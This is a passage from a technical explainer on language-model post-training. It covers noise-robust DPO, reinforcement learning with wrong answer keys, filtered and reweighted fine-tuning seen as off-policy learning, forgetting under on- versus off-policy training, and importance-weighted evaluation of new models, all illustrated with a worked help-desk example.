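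Suppose that people prefer the guide (B) over the short fix in 80% of comparisons, that β is 1, and that training starts from the clone, which sends B to 20% of customers. DPO multiplies the odds of B by 80/20 = 4, so the trained model sends B to half of the customers. But if a random 20% of the recorded preferences are reversed, B is the recorded preference in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. The trained model then sends B to 35% of customers, which is more than the clone does but less than it would with correct preferences.

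Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this with the same idea as surrogate rewards. If ε is the chance of a flip, their loss is:

[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average this equals the loss from accurate preferences, so it brings the share of B in the example back to 50%. An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. That has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the preferences and would leave the share of B at 28%.

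Like surrogate rewards, robust DPO requires more data. At a flip rate of ε, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews. A small language model had to continue a review so that it came out positive, and a separate program scored the result. With accurate preferences, ordinary DPO scored 0.99. After the researchers flipped 40% of the preferences, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO scored 0.83, while robust DPO still scored 0.99. The conservative loss did help in a different pipeline, where it was used to train a separate reward model. That pipeline scored 0.78 without any correction, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss.

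These conditions suited the method because the researchers used only pairs with a clear difference in score and made the flips themselves, at random and at a known rate. They also tested the method on real human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, assuming a flip rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved a Llama model's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. But if people chose the wrong answer mainly because it was longer, correcting for a single flip rate would not remove the bias. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) models uncertainty about the preferences themselves and reports better results with noisy preferences than existing versions of DPO.

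### Wrong answer keys

Language models now learn much of their mathematics through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts each question several times, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then scores each attempt relative to the others:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

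Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If every attempt at a question earns the same reward, all the scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

When the answer key for a question is wrong, the errors in feedback are dependent, because the key rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. How much harm this does should depend on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer.

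Suppose a model has two ways of tackling a question. Careful working leads to the right answer 60% of the time and to a tempting wrong answer 10% of the time. A shortcut leads to the right answer 30% of the time and to the tempting one 40% of the time. If a share g of the keys contain the tempting answer, the average rewards are:

Careful working: 0.6(1 − g) + 0.1g

Shortcut: 0.3(1 − g) + 0.4g

Careful working earns more until half of the keys are wrong, after which the shortcut earns more. If the wrong keys instead contain answers the model never gives, careful working averages 0.6(1 − g) and the shortcut averages 0.3(1 − g), so careful working stays ahead as long as any keys are correct.

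#### Large gains from wrong labels

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had already seen a great deal of mathematical text, on labels intended to be wrong. They sampled 64 answers to each question, took the most common one as the label, and kept only the questions where it disagreed with the answer key. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct labels. Rewarding answers at random raised accuracy by 21.4 points, and rewarding any answer in the right format raised it by 13.8.

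Wrong labels might help for two reasons. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them may be mostly sound. Also, only attempts with a readable final answer earn the reward, which encourages the right format.

Much of the improvement seems to come from habits the model already had. Before this training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training on almost any reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. Llama models and the open model OLMo 2, which lack this habit, gained little from wrong labels or got worse.

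The starting accuracy of 49.4% may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this and similar papers should have compared their results with the untrained model's accuracy under a standard prompt. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper, puts this at 64.3%. From that baseline, wrong labels added about 9 points and correct labels about 14. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same difference between Qwen and Llama. It also concluded that a mismatch between the training and test prompts had probably lowered the measured starting accuracy.

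Some of the MATH-500 questions may have been in Qwen's training data too. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each question and completed 55% of the questions word for word, compared with 4% for a Llama model. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data cutoff, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct labels. The other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

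In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a side effect of GRPO. The algorithm limits how far each update can change the model, and this limit tends to favour behaviour that was already likely. They now say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also finds that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour when the prompt already brings it out.

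#### Checking the wrong labels

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) rechecked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used. In a sample of 20 supposedly wrong labels, eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, other software and some manual inspection, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 questions with wrong labels.

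They then trained the same Qwen model on the cleaned-up set. On MATH-500, it scored 9 points lower than a model trained on correct labels. The gap was 10 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for format. With one attempt per question, it scored slightly higher on average than the untrained model, but with several attempts, the share of questions it solved was up to 6 points lower. The training had made the model more consistent but no better at mathematics.

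The model also learned wrong labels more easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with them than with correct labels, because the wrong labels were the answers it was already most likely to give. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias.

Labels chosen at random did far more damage, leaving the model between 7 and 28 points below its starting accuracy, possibly because GRPO gives a very high score to a rare match. If one attempt in 16 happens to match a random label, it gets a score of 3.9, and the model learns from that chance match.

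Zhu and Kang also tried five improved algorithms on data with half of the labels wrong. None did consistently better than plain GRPO. One of them, which corrects for known error rates, failed even when given the true rates. It assumes that right answers are mislabeled at one fixed rate and wrong answers at another, and that these rates are the same for every question. But a wrong answer key causes all the right answers to one question to be rejected, while the right answers to another question may all be accepted.

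#### Answers the model can and cannot produce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared two kinds of wrong label. *Active* labels were wrong answers that the model itself had just given, and *inactive* labels were strings that it was very unlikely to produce. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 questions and measured its average accuracy on six sets of mathematical problems, which was 24.8% before training.

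| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The largest difference was at 90%, where active labels left the model worse than it started and inactive ones did not. This fits the shortcut example. But at 50%, inactive labels damaged mathematical accuracy almost as much as active ones did, although active labels did more damage on tests in other subjects.

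Wasted attempts, the explanation Yang and colleagues give for the harm from inactive labels, can't fully account for it. They point out that a question produces no learning signal if no attempt at it can be marked "right". But accuracy fell by more than 8 points as the number of usable questions dropped from 720 to 400, and then hardly changed as it dropped to 80.

They also propose repairing labels during training. If the model's most common answer to a question stays the same and becomes more frequent, the method replaces the label with that answer. With half the labels wrong, this raised accuracy to 44.9% for inactive labels and 41.9% for active ones. Their theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. That assumption does not hold in the data from Shao and colleagues, where the wrong labels were the model's most common answers from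 the beginning. On those questions, the method would tend to keep the wrong label.

#### Tolerance that varies by model

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models got worse when 50% of the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in training data.

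The Llama model's training reward in mathematics was almost the same whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising the labels. Its reasoning often failed to support its final answers, even when those answers were right. To test whether earlier training was responsible, Rahman and colleagues gave a small Llama model another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 worked solutions. The model could then improve even with 70% wrong labels. The worked solutions alone were not enough. The difference between the two families therefore seems to depend on what the models learned beforehand rather than on their design.

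#### Why the results disagree

The four studies used different wrong labels and judged success in different ways:

| Study | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | The model's most common answer, where it disagreed with the key | Supposedly 100%, in fact at most 84% | The model before training |
| Zhu and Kang | The same, after removing labels that were right | Up to 100% | A model trained on correct labels |
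| Yang and colleagues | Wrong answers from the model, or strings it would not produce | 10% to 90% | The same training with repaired labels |
| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most common wrong answer, on questions it sometimes solved | Up to 90% | A model trained on correct labels |

Shao et al. and Zhu and Kang disagree less than they appear to. On MATH-500, training on wrong labels scored 5 points below training on correct ones in the first study and 9 points below in the second, so removing the accidentally correct labels can explain at most about 4 points. The two studies disagree mostly about which baseline to use. A 24-point gain looks like learning when the baseline is a badly prompted model, but much less so when the baseline is a model that has only learned the right format.

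The tolerance Rahman and colleagues found is also compatible with the losses Zhu and Kang found. When 70% of the labels are wrong, the other 30% still reward sound reasoning, and all the questions update the same network. Rahman and colleagues also used only questions that the model could already solve at least once in 16 attempts, so there was usually some correct reasoning to reinforce. Shao and colleagues had selected questions on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong, and with no correct labels left, the reward never favoured the right answer. Even so, Zhu and Kang's losses grew steadily, from an average of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%, and they found no level of error that was harmless.

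Gupta and Joshi similarly distinguish these studies from the earlier one in which a Qwen model learned despite flipped rewards for 40% of questions. Those flips were random, while the wrong labels in these studies follow the model's own mistakes.

Real answer keys contain accidental errors. Zhu and Kang examined 600 questions from BIRD, a collection of tasks in which a model turns a plain English question into a database query, and found errors in 372 of them. They corrected the errors and trained five models on both the original and corrected versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected version, and adjusting the algorithm for the error rates did not reliably close the gap.

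## Fine-tuning on demonstrations as a form of off-policy learning

Developers often fine-tune a language model only on answers that passed some check, such as a match with an answer key. The training is ordinary behaviour cloning, but because the check selects examples by their outcomes, the method is a cautious form of off-policy learning. To see what it achieves, suppose again that the feedback is accurate and the help-desk agents choose replies at random.

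### A lower bound on value

Let μ be the logging policy, π the model in training, and r the reward, which must not be negative. The value of π is the average, over logged answers, of the importance weight times the reward:

V(π) = E[(π(a | x) / μ(a | x)) r]

As noted earlier, an importance weight w is never less than 1 + log w. The two are equal only when w is 1. Putting 1 + log w in place of the weight gives:

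V(π) ≥ E[r log π(a | x)] + C

C = E[r (1 − log μ(a | x))]

C doesn't depend on π, so we can ignore it during training. The remaining term is the usual log-likelihood, with each answer weighted by its reward. If r is 1 for answers that passed the check and 0 for the rest, maximising this weighted log-likelihood means fine-tuning on the answers that passed. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses this derivation to train models that ask clarifying questions. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) makes the same point about curated data in general.

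When π equals μ, every importance weight is 1 and the bound equals the true value. Training therefore starts from a point where the two agree, and if it raises the bound, the true value must end up higher than it started, apart from sampling error. (Some statements of the result leave out C. The right-hand side is then never above zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the inequality is true of every policy and guarantees nothing.)

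Here are the value and the bound for several help-desk policies:

| Share of customers sent B | Value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the agents) | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 26% | 0.552 | 0.546 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| 99% | 0.698 | −0.989 |

The bound peaks at 26%, while the true value keeps rising until every customer gets the step-by-step guide (B). A learner that maximises the bound stops early because the bound becomes very loose as the policy moves away from the agents' habits.

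### Filtering in rounds

The peak is at 26% because, as before, that is B's share of the solved cases. In general, filtering multiplies the probability of each action by its success rate and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a given context, the gain in value is:

variance of the actions' success rates under the logging policy / current value

At the help desk, this is 0.0064 / 0.54, or about 0.012. The gain is small if the logged actions all work about equally well, or if nearly every row contains the same action.

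Filtering the same log again changes nothing, since the same 540 cases pass. To make further progress, the desk has to put the new policy to work, log new cases and filter those. Each round multiplies the odds of B by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4:

| Rounds of filtering, each on fresh data | Share sent B | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 57% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.68 |
| 20 | 99.5% | 0.70 |

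STaR and ReST, two well-known methods for training language models on their own successful answers, follow this pattern. Fresh data is easy to collect when a program can check the answers. For the help desk, ten rounds would require thousands more customers, and most of them would get the worse reply until the fifth round.

### Getting more from the old log

Qin and Springenberg's method, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), tightens the bound without new data. The idea is to compare π with a third policy, π′, instead of with the logging policy:

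V(π) ≥ E[(π′(a | x) / μ(a | x)) r log π(a | x)] + a constant

This bound is tight when π equals π′, so the developer can set π′ to a recent copy of the model and keep updating π′. After the first round at the help desk, the weights would be 0.93 for the short fix (A) and 1.30 for B. The 400 solved cases of A then count as 370 and the 140 solved cases of B count as 181, so the next policy sends B to 33% of customers. A second round on fresh data would give the same share on average.

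With enough rows, the desk would eventually always send B if it kept repeating this procedure. For long answers, however, the weights can become extreme, and capping them can keep the desk from reaching that point. If it capped the weights at 2, B's share would stop at 56% however often it repeated the procedure.

Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and describe the method as competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions outside their training domain. In three comparisons, importance weighting beat ordinary fine-tuning once (37.7% to 31.7%) and lost twice (32.4% to 32.8%, and 27.0% to 30.6%). A tighter bound applies only to the value on the kind of questions in the log, so it doesn't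 guarantee anything about other subjects.

### What the failures contain

Filtering the help-desk log discards 460 of its 1,000 rows. The remaining 540 are not enough to tell whether reply B solved 140 cases out of 200 or 140 out of 1,400. Importance weighting partly makes up for this, because the propensities indicate how often the agents tried each reply.

Filtering also shifts training toward questions that the model already solves often. If a model attempts every question 16 times, a question it always solves contributes 16 answers, while one it solves once contributes a single answer.

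When rewards are graded, a pass mark also loses information, because an answer that scores 10 counts the same as one that only just passes. Mukherjee and colleagues instead weight each conversation by its actual reward, and report major gains over filtering and DPO. But the result then depends on where the reward scale starts. If the help desk scored a solved case as 10 and an unsolved one as 9, B's share would rise only from 20% to 20.3%.

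They also try standardising the rewards, as GRPO does. Failures then have negative weights, so the model learns to avoid them. But the lower bound no longer holds, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

#### Why negative weights are dangerous

As the probability of an answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. If a failed answer has a negative weight, a learner can therefore keep raising its objective forever by making that answer less likely. This does little harm in on-policy training, because the model soon stops producing the answer. A fixed log still contains the answer on every pass, so training keeps changing the model's parameters to make it less likely.

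Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own earlier answers, scoring right ones +1 and wrong ones −1. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, improved the model at first, but by the end of training most of its solutions didn't state an answer in the required form.

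Their solution, TOPR, treats the two kinds of answer differently:

weight of a successful answer = 1

weight of a failed answer = −min(π(a | x) / μ(a | x), 1)

Successes get full weight, as in ordinary fine-tuning. A failure starts with a weight of −1, which fades to zero as the model stops giving that answer. The paper proves that this weighting puts an upper limit on the objective, and that any fixed minimum weight for failures would remove the limit.

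On the original help-desk log, TOPR would end up sending B to 42% of customers, compared with 26% for filtering. The desk could also give failures more weight. Successes make up 54% of the total weight at the start of training, and reducing this to 15% would raise B's share to 87%. Ten rounds of filtering would reach about the same share, but reweighting requires no new customers.

The best balance in the experiments was similar. Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, was highest when successes carried roughly 10–20% of the weight. On GSM8K, it fell markedly when they carried more than half. TOPR clearly beat training on successes alone, and it nearly doubled the original model's accuracy on MATH.

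In another experiment with several rounds, Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct answer to each question and filled the rest of the training set with failures. Training on this set gave 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% when answers were sampled uniformly. The method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, when correct answers were still scarce.

TOPR requires the probability that the logging policy gave to each failed answer. These probabilities are easy to get when an earlier version of the model wrote the log, as in these experiments, but nobody knows them for answers written by people.

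### Reweighting demonstrations without outcomes

Many fine-tuning datasets contain one demonstration per question and no failures. Several recent methods try to improve training on such data by weighting some tokens or questions more than others.

#### Weighting by probability

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary fine-tuning is equivalent to on-policy learning, in which the model learns from its own samples, with a reward of 1 for exactly matching the demonstration, 0 for anything else, and a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives the demonstrated answer. If that probability is 1%, the model would produce the answer about once in 100 attempts, so each exact match would have to count 100 times to have the same effect as training on the demonstration directly. *GFT* (2026) derives the same equivalence.

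Wu and colleagues blame the 1/π weight for unstable training and poor generalisation. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability:

ordinary loss = −log π(token)

DFT loss = −[π(token)] log π(token)

The square brackets mean that training treats the probability inside them as a fixed number.

The argument about instability is weaker than it looks, because ordinary fine-tuning never draws the imagined samples and so doesn't suffer from their variance. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the gradient on a demonstrated token's logit as 1 − π, where π is the probability the model assigns to that token, so it can't exceed 1.

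However, DFT changes what the model learns, because its updates maximise π(token) instead of log π(token). At the help desk, DFT would therefore always send A, the agents' most common reply. As with the slips discussed earlier, this helps when unusual tokens are errors or arbitrary choices of wording, and hurts when they contain information the model lacks.

Wu and colleagues' results fit this description. They fine-tuned models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6% with DFT. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 11.0% with DFT. On factual questions from Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. If the model assigns the correct name a probability of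 0.001, DFT multiplies the update for that token by 0.001, so the model barely learns it.

The mathematical gains warrant caution for two reasons. The derivation concerns whole answers, but weighting whole answers by their probability left the small Qwen model's average at 15.8%. Only the token-by-token version worked, so the theory doesn't fully explain its success. The starting scores may also be too low. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 40.1% to 68.2% on MATH-500 with DFT, but the same model reportedly scores 64.3% without fine-tuning when given a standard prompt, so DFT may have added much less than 28 points.

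#### Adding an anchor

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT models drift a long way from the original model. DFT gives more weight to answers that are already likely, which makes them likelier still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

ASFT loss = DFT loss + λ KL(π₀ ‖ π)

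They compared it with other methods on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 training examples for each subject:

| Method | Medical questions | Writing code | Hours of medical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4% | 20.3% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 26.4% | 0.5 |
| iw-SFT | 33.0% | 25.7% | 8.3 |
| DFT | 26.0% | 19.8% | 0.5 |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 27.0% | 0.6 |
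| GRPO | 32.5% | | 51.2 |
| DAPO (a variant of GRPO) | 42.3% | | 21.6 |

On medical questions, ASFT nearly matched the best reinforcement learning result and took about 3% as long, although it needed more than twice as much memory as ordinary fine-tuning. A version that trains only a small set of added weights used little extra memory and scored 39.5%. ASFT also beat ordinary fine-tuning and DFT on four other models with up to 72 billion parameters.

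The size of the medical gain is surprising because neither DFT nor the penalty helped by itself. DFT alone left the model worse than it started, and ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of penalty scored 31.0%. ASFT's advantage was much smaller in other subjects. On code, it led ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.6 points, and on mathematics with 30,000 examples, DFT did slightly better than ASFT.

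#### Weighting by what the model cannot yet do

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, give each question a weight that depends on the model's current ability. During training, the model attempts each question twice, and a program checks the answers. The loss on the demonstration is then:

weight = 1 − share of attempts that were right

loss = −weight × log π(demonstration)

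A question that the model gets right twice has a weight of 0, and one that it gets wrong twice has a weight of 1. The model never trains on its own attempts, which affect only how strongly it learns from the demonstration. A hard question therefore still provides a useful example even if every attempt fails. The method relies on an accurate answer key, since a question with a wrong key would usually keep its full weight.

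Wen and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions, with solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. GRPO used eight attempts per question and no demonstrations.

| Test and model size | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-weighted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 0.6 billion | 22.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 36.2% |
| MATH-500, 1.7 billion | 56.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
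| MATH-500, 4 billion | 69.6% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 71.4% |
| GPQA, 0.6 billion | 14.1% | 15.7% | 20.2% | 26.8% |
| GPQA, 1.7 billion | 25.8% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 28.8% |
| GPQA, 4 billion | 10.1% | 27.3% | 32.3% | 30.3% |

(The 4-billion-parameter model's low starting score on GPQA reflects trouble following the instructions.)

Self-weighting beat ordinary fine-tuning in five of these six comparisons and tied in the other. Using more than two attempts per question brought little further benefit. Random weights with the same average did worse, so the gains don't come just from making smaller updates. Some of the paper's other results are less reliable because AIME has only 30 questions. On AIME 2025, for example, the smallest model improved from 3.3% to 10% with 16 attempts per question, which means it solved two more questions.

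DFT gives less weight to tokens the model assigns low probability, while self-weighting gives more weight to questions the model can't solve. Both can make sense, despite seeming opposed, because a model may need to learn the method in a hard solution but not the author's exact wording.

#### What positive weights cannot do

Li and colleagues point out that DFT and similar methods never give a demonstrated token a negative weight. These methods can change how strongly the model learns from a token, but they can't directly teach it to avoid the token. They acknowledge that this point applies to one part of the training loss and doesn't prove that reweighting must fail.

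How much this matters depends on the log. The help desk's log contains both replies, and raising the probability of B lowers the probability of A, so suitable positive weights could produce any mix of the two. A log with only one demonstration for each question contains no alternative to favour.

SCALE starts with ordinary fine-tuning and freezes the resulting model. It then learns how strongly to apply the changes from fine-tuning at each token and in each part of the network, and it can amplify or reverse a change. On mathematics, SCALE scored 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than DFT for three Qwen models.

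SCALE chooses these settings to make the model's predictions more confident, without checking whether they are right. Li and colleagues show that in a simple two-answer case, this helps if the model already favours the right answer and hurts if it favours the wrong one. At the help desk, a more confident clone would send A even more often.

### Does on-policy training generalise better or forget less?

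Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that off-policy training, which uses answers from sources other than the model, can introduce behaviour the model would rarely produce by itself, while on-policy training can correct the mistakes the model actually makes.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning on tasks that included navigating from images, then changed the rules or the appearance of the tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over what they had learned to the new versions, but models fine-tuned on demonstrations did not. The researchers had to fine-tune first, because reinforcement learning worked only once the model produced answers in a stable format.

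The two kinds of training in comparisons like this differ in who wrote the answers, whether the learner sees failures, and whether new outcomes arrive during training. If reinforcement learning does better, we can't tell which difference matters.

#### Why on-policy training forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) come closer to isolating the cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. They ran dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning weakened them as it improved performance on the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics.

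The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. The researchers tested this further on a small problem in which a network labeled images of handwritten digits. A label counted as correct if it was even for an even digit or odd for an odd one, so many different policies could score 100%. Forgetting followed almost the same curve against KL divergence for both kinds of training, and the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

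They then chose fine-tuning labels that were correct but otherwise as close as possible to the original network's predictions. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning result. Forgetting therefore depended much more on which answers the network learned to give than on the algorithm used to train it.

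Training on a model's own filtered answers helps because it preserves preferences that don't affect success. Filtering multiplies each answer's probability by its success rate, so two answers that work equally well keep their relative odds. If the model prefers one of two equally good explanations, it will still prefer it afterwards. Demonstrations from another author would change that preference with no benefit to the task.

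Learning from failures doesn't seem to be necessary for this advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a simple on-policy method that gives wrong answers no weight, and models trained with it also stayed closer to the original model than models trained on outside answers did.

#### Why sampling should help at all

It is less obvious why on-policy training should do better when a developer already has a fixed set of human preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider the usual two-stage procedure, in which a developer trains a reward model on the preferences and then uses it to grade new answers. The reward model can't contain more information about the preferences than the data it was trained on, and sampling answers from the language model adds none. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, this procedure and direct training on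 the preferences lead to the same policy. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent equivalent sets of rules.

In practice, the two-stage procedure usually works better. Swamy and colleagues, who ran experiments on summarising text, favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, a customer can recognise a repair guide that works without being able to write it. If so, the reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search for answers that satisfy that rule. They also tested other explanations, such as better regularisation, but none accounted for the whole difference.

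The equivalence doesn't cover training that actually tests each new answer. Reweighting the help desk's old log matched a second round on average, but a real second round would also provide results from another 1,000 customers. Running a new program or checking a new proof also adds information that isn't in the original log.

#### Later evidence

Wen and colleagues' results support part of the original claim. GRPO beat ordinary fine-tuning on GPQA at all three model sizes, although the training questions were about mathematics. But for the largest model, fine-tuning did better on mathematics, by 76.4% to 71.4%. The demonstrations used for fine-tuning came from a model with 235 billion parameters, so the fine-tuned model could learn methods that a model trained with GRPO would have had to discover by trial and error.

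*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of the difference to the training data and proposes filtering the examples used to train vision-language models. It also notes that small models can reason better after learning from a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

Changing the fine-tuning procedure can also reduce forgetting. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a safeguard from reinforcement learning. For each demonstrated token, the model maximises:

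min(π(token) / π_old(token), 1 + ε)

π_old is a recent copy of the model. With an ε of 0.28, once a token's probability has risen by 28%, the token stops affecting training until the copy is next updated. The model can still learn the demonstrations, but in smaller steps.

The researchers trained two models on long mathematical solutions and compared their average scores:

| Model | Test subjects | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Proximal fine-tuning |
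|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | Mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Other subjects | 59.9 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Other subjects | 52.7 | 50.5 | 59.3 |

The proximal method scored about one point lower than ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics but much higher elsewhere. The largest difference was in following instructions, where the Llama model's score fell from 78.1 to 33.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.8 with the proximal method. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning didn't help, so penalizing drift doesn't automatically preserve a model's earlier abilities.

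The advantage lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. After that stage, the Qwen model that had started with proximal fine-tuning scored slightly higher in mathematics than the one that had started with ordinary fine-tuning, and averaged 64.1 on other subjects compared with 59.9.

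## Judging a new language model from old logs

A developer with a new language model often has a log of an older model's answers and readers' ratings of them. Using that log to estimate how people would rate the new model is off-policy evaluation, where each action is a whole answer. The estimators that worked for two fixed help-desk replies are hard to use here because two models almost never write exactly the same answer.

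### Importance weights over long answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The importance weight is therefore also a product:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

Each ρ is the new model's probability of a token divided by the old model's, and T is the number of tokens. A 200-token answer has a weight of about 52 if every ratio is 1.02, and about 190 million if every ratio is 1.1.

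The weights average 1 over everything the old model might write, so a few enormous ones have to go with a great many that are close to zero. Suppose the token ratios vary independently, typically by about 10% in either direction. A log of 1,000 answers is then worth this much:

| Tokens per answer | Median weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.37 | 135 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 18 |
| 800 | 0.02 | Too few rows to estimate anything |

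As Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, explain, the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

Overlap holds in theory, since a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero. But almost none of the answers the new model would write appear in the log, so the average weight in a real log can be far from 1. *Advantage Matching* (2026) found that average weights deviated from 1 even between a model in training and the copy that generated its answers. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the two. Either the recorded probabilities were slightly wrong or the sample lacked the rare answers with large weights.

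Developers who train on slightly outdated answers limit the weights in several ways. GRPO weights each token separately, while GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every ratio is 1.02, GSPO gives a weight of 1.02 to both a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer, although their true weights, w, are 1.5 and 52. For answers that score above average, Shen and colleagues replace w with w² × exp(3(1 − w)), which is 1 when w is 1 and nearly 0 when w is 52. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 70.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 59.1% for the next best method. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the method only tied with the best alternative.

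These fixes suit training, where a biased update can still improve the model. They are less suitable for evaluation because they shrink or ignore the weights of the answers the new model favours.

### Weighting groups of answers

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, weight groups of actions instead of single actions. The groups come from features of the action, such as a film's genre. For features e, the weight is:

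w(x, e) = P(e | x, new policy) / P(e | x, logging policy)

Suppose a language model now writes the help desk's replies. Every reply is different, but 20% are still step-by-step guides, and the success rates are unchanged. If a new model writes only guides, each logged guide has a weight of 5, and the estimate is again 0.70, even if the new model never repeats a logged sentence.

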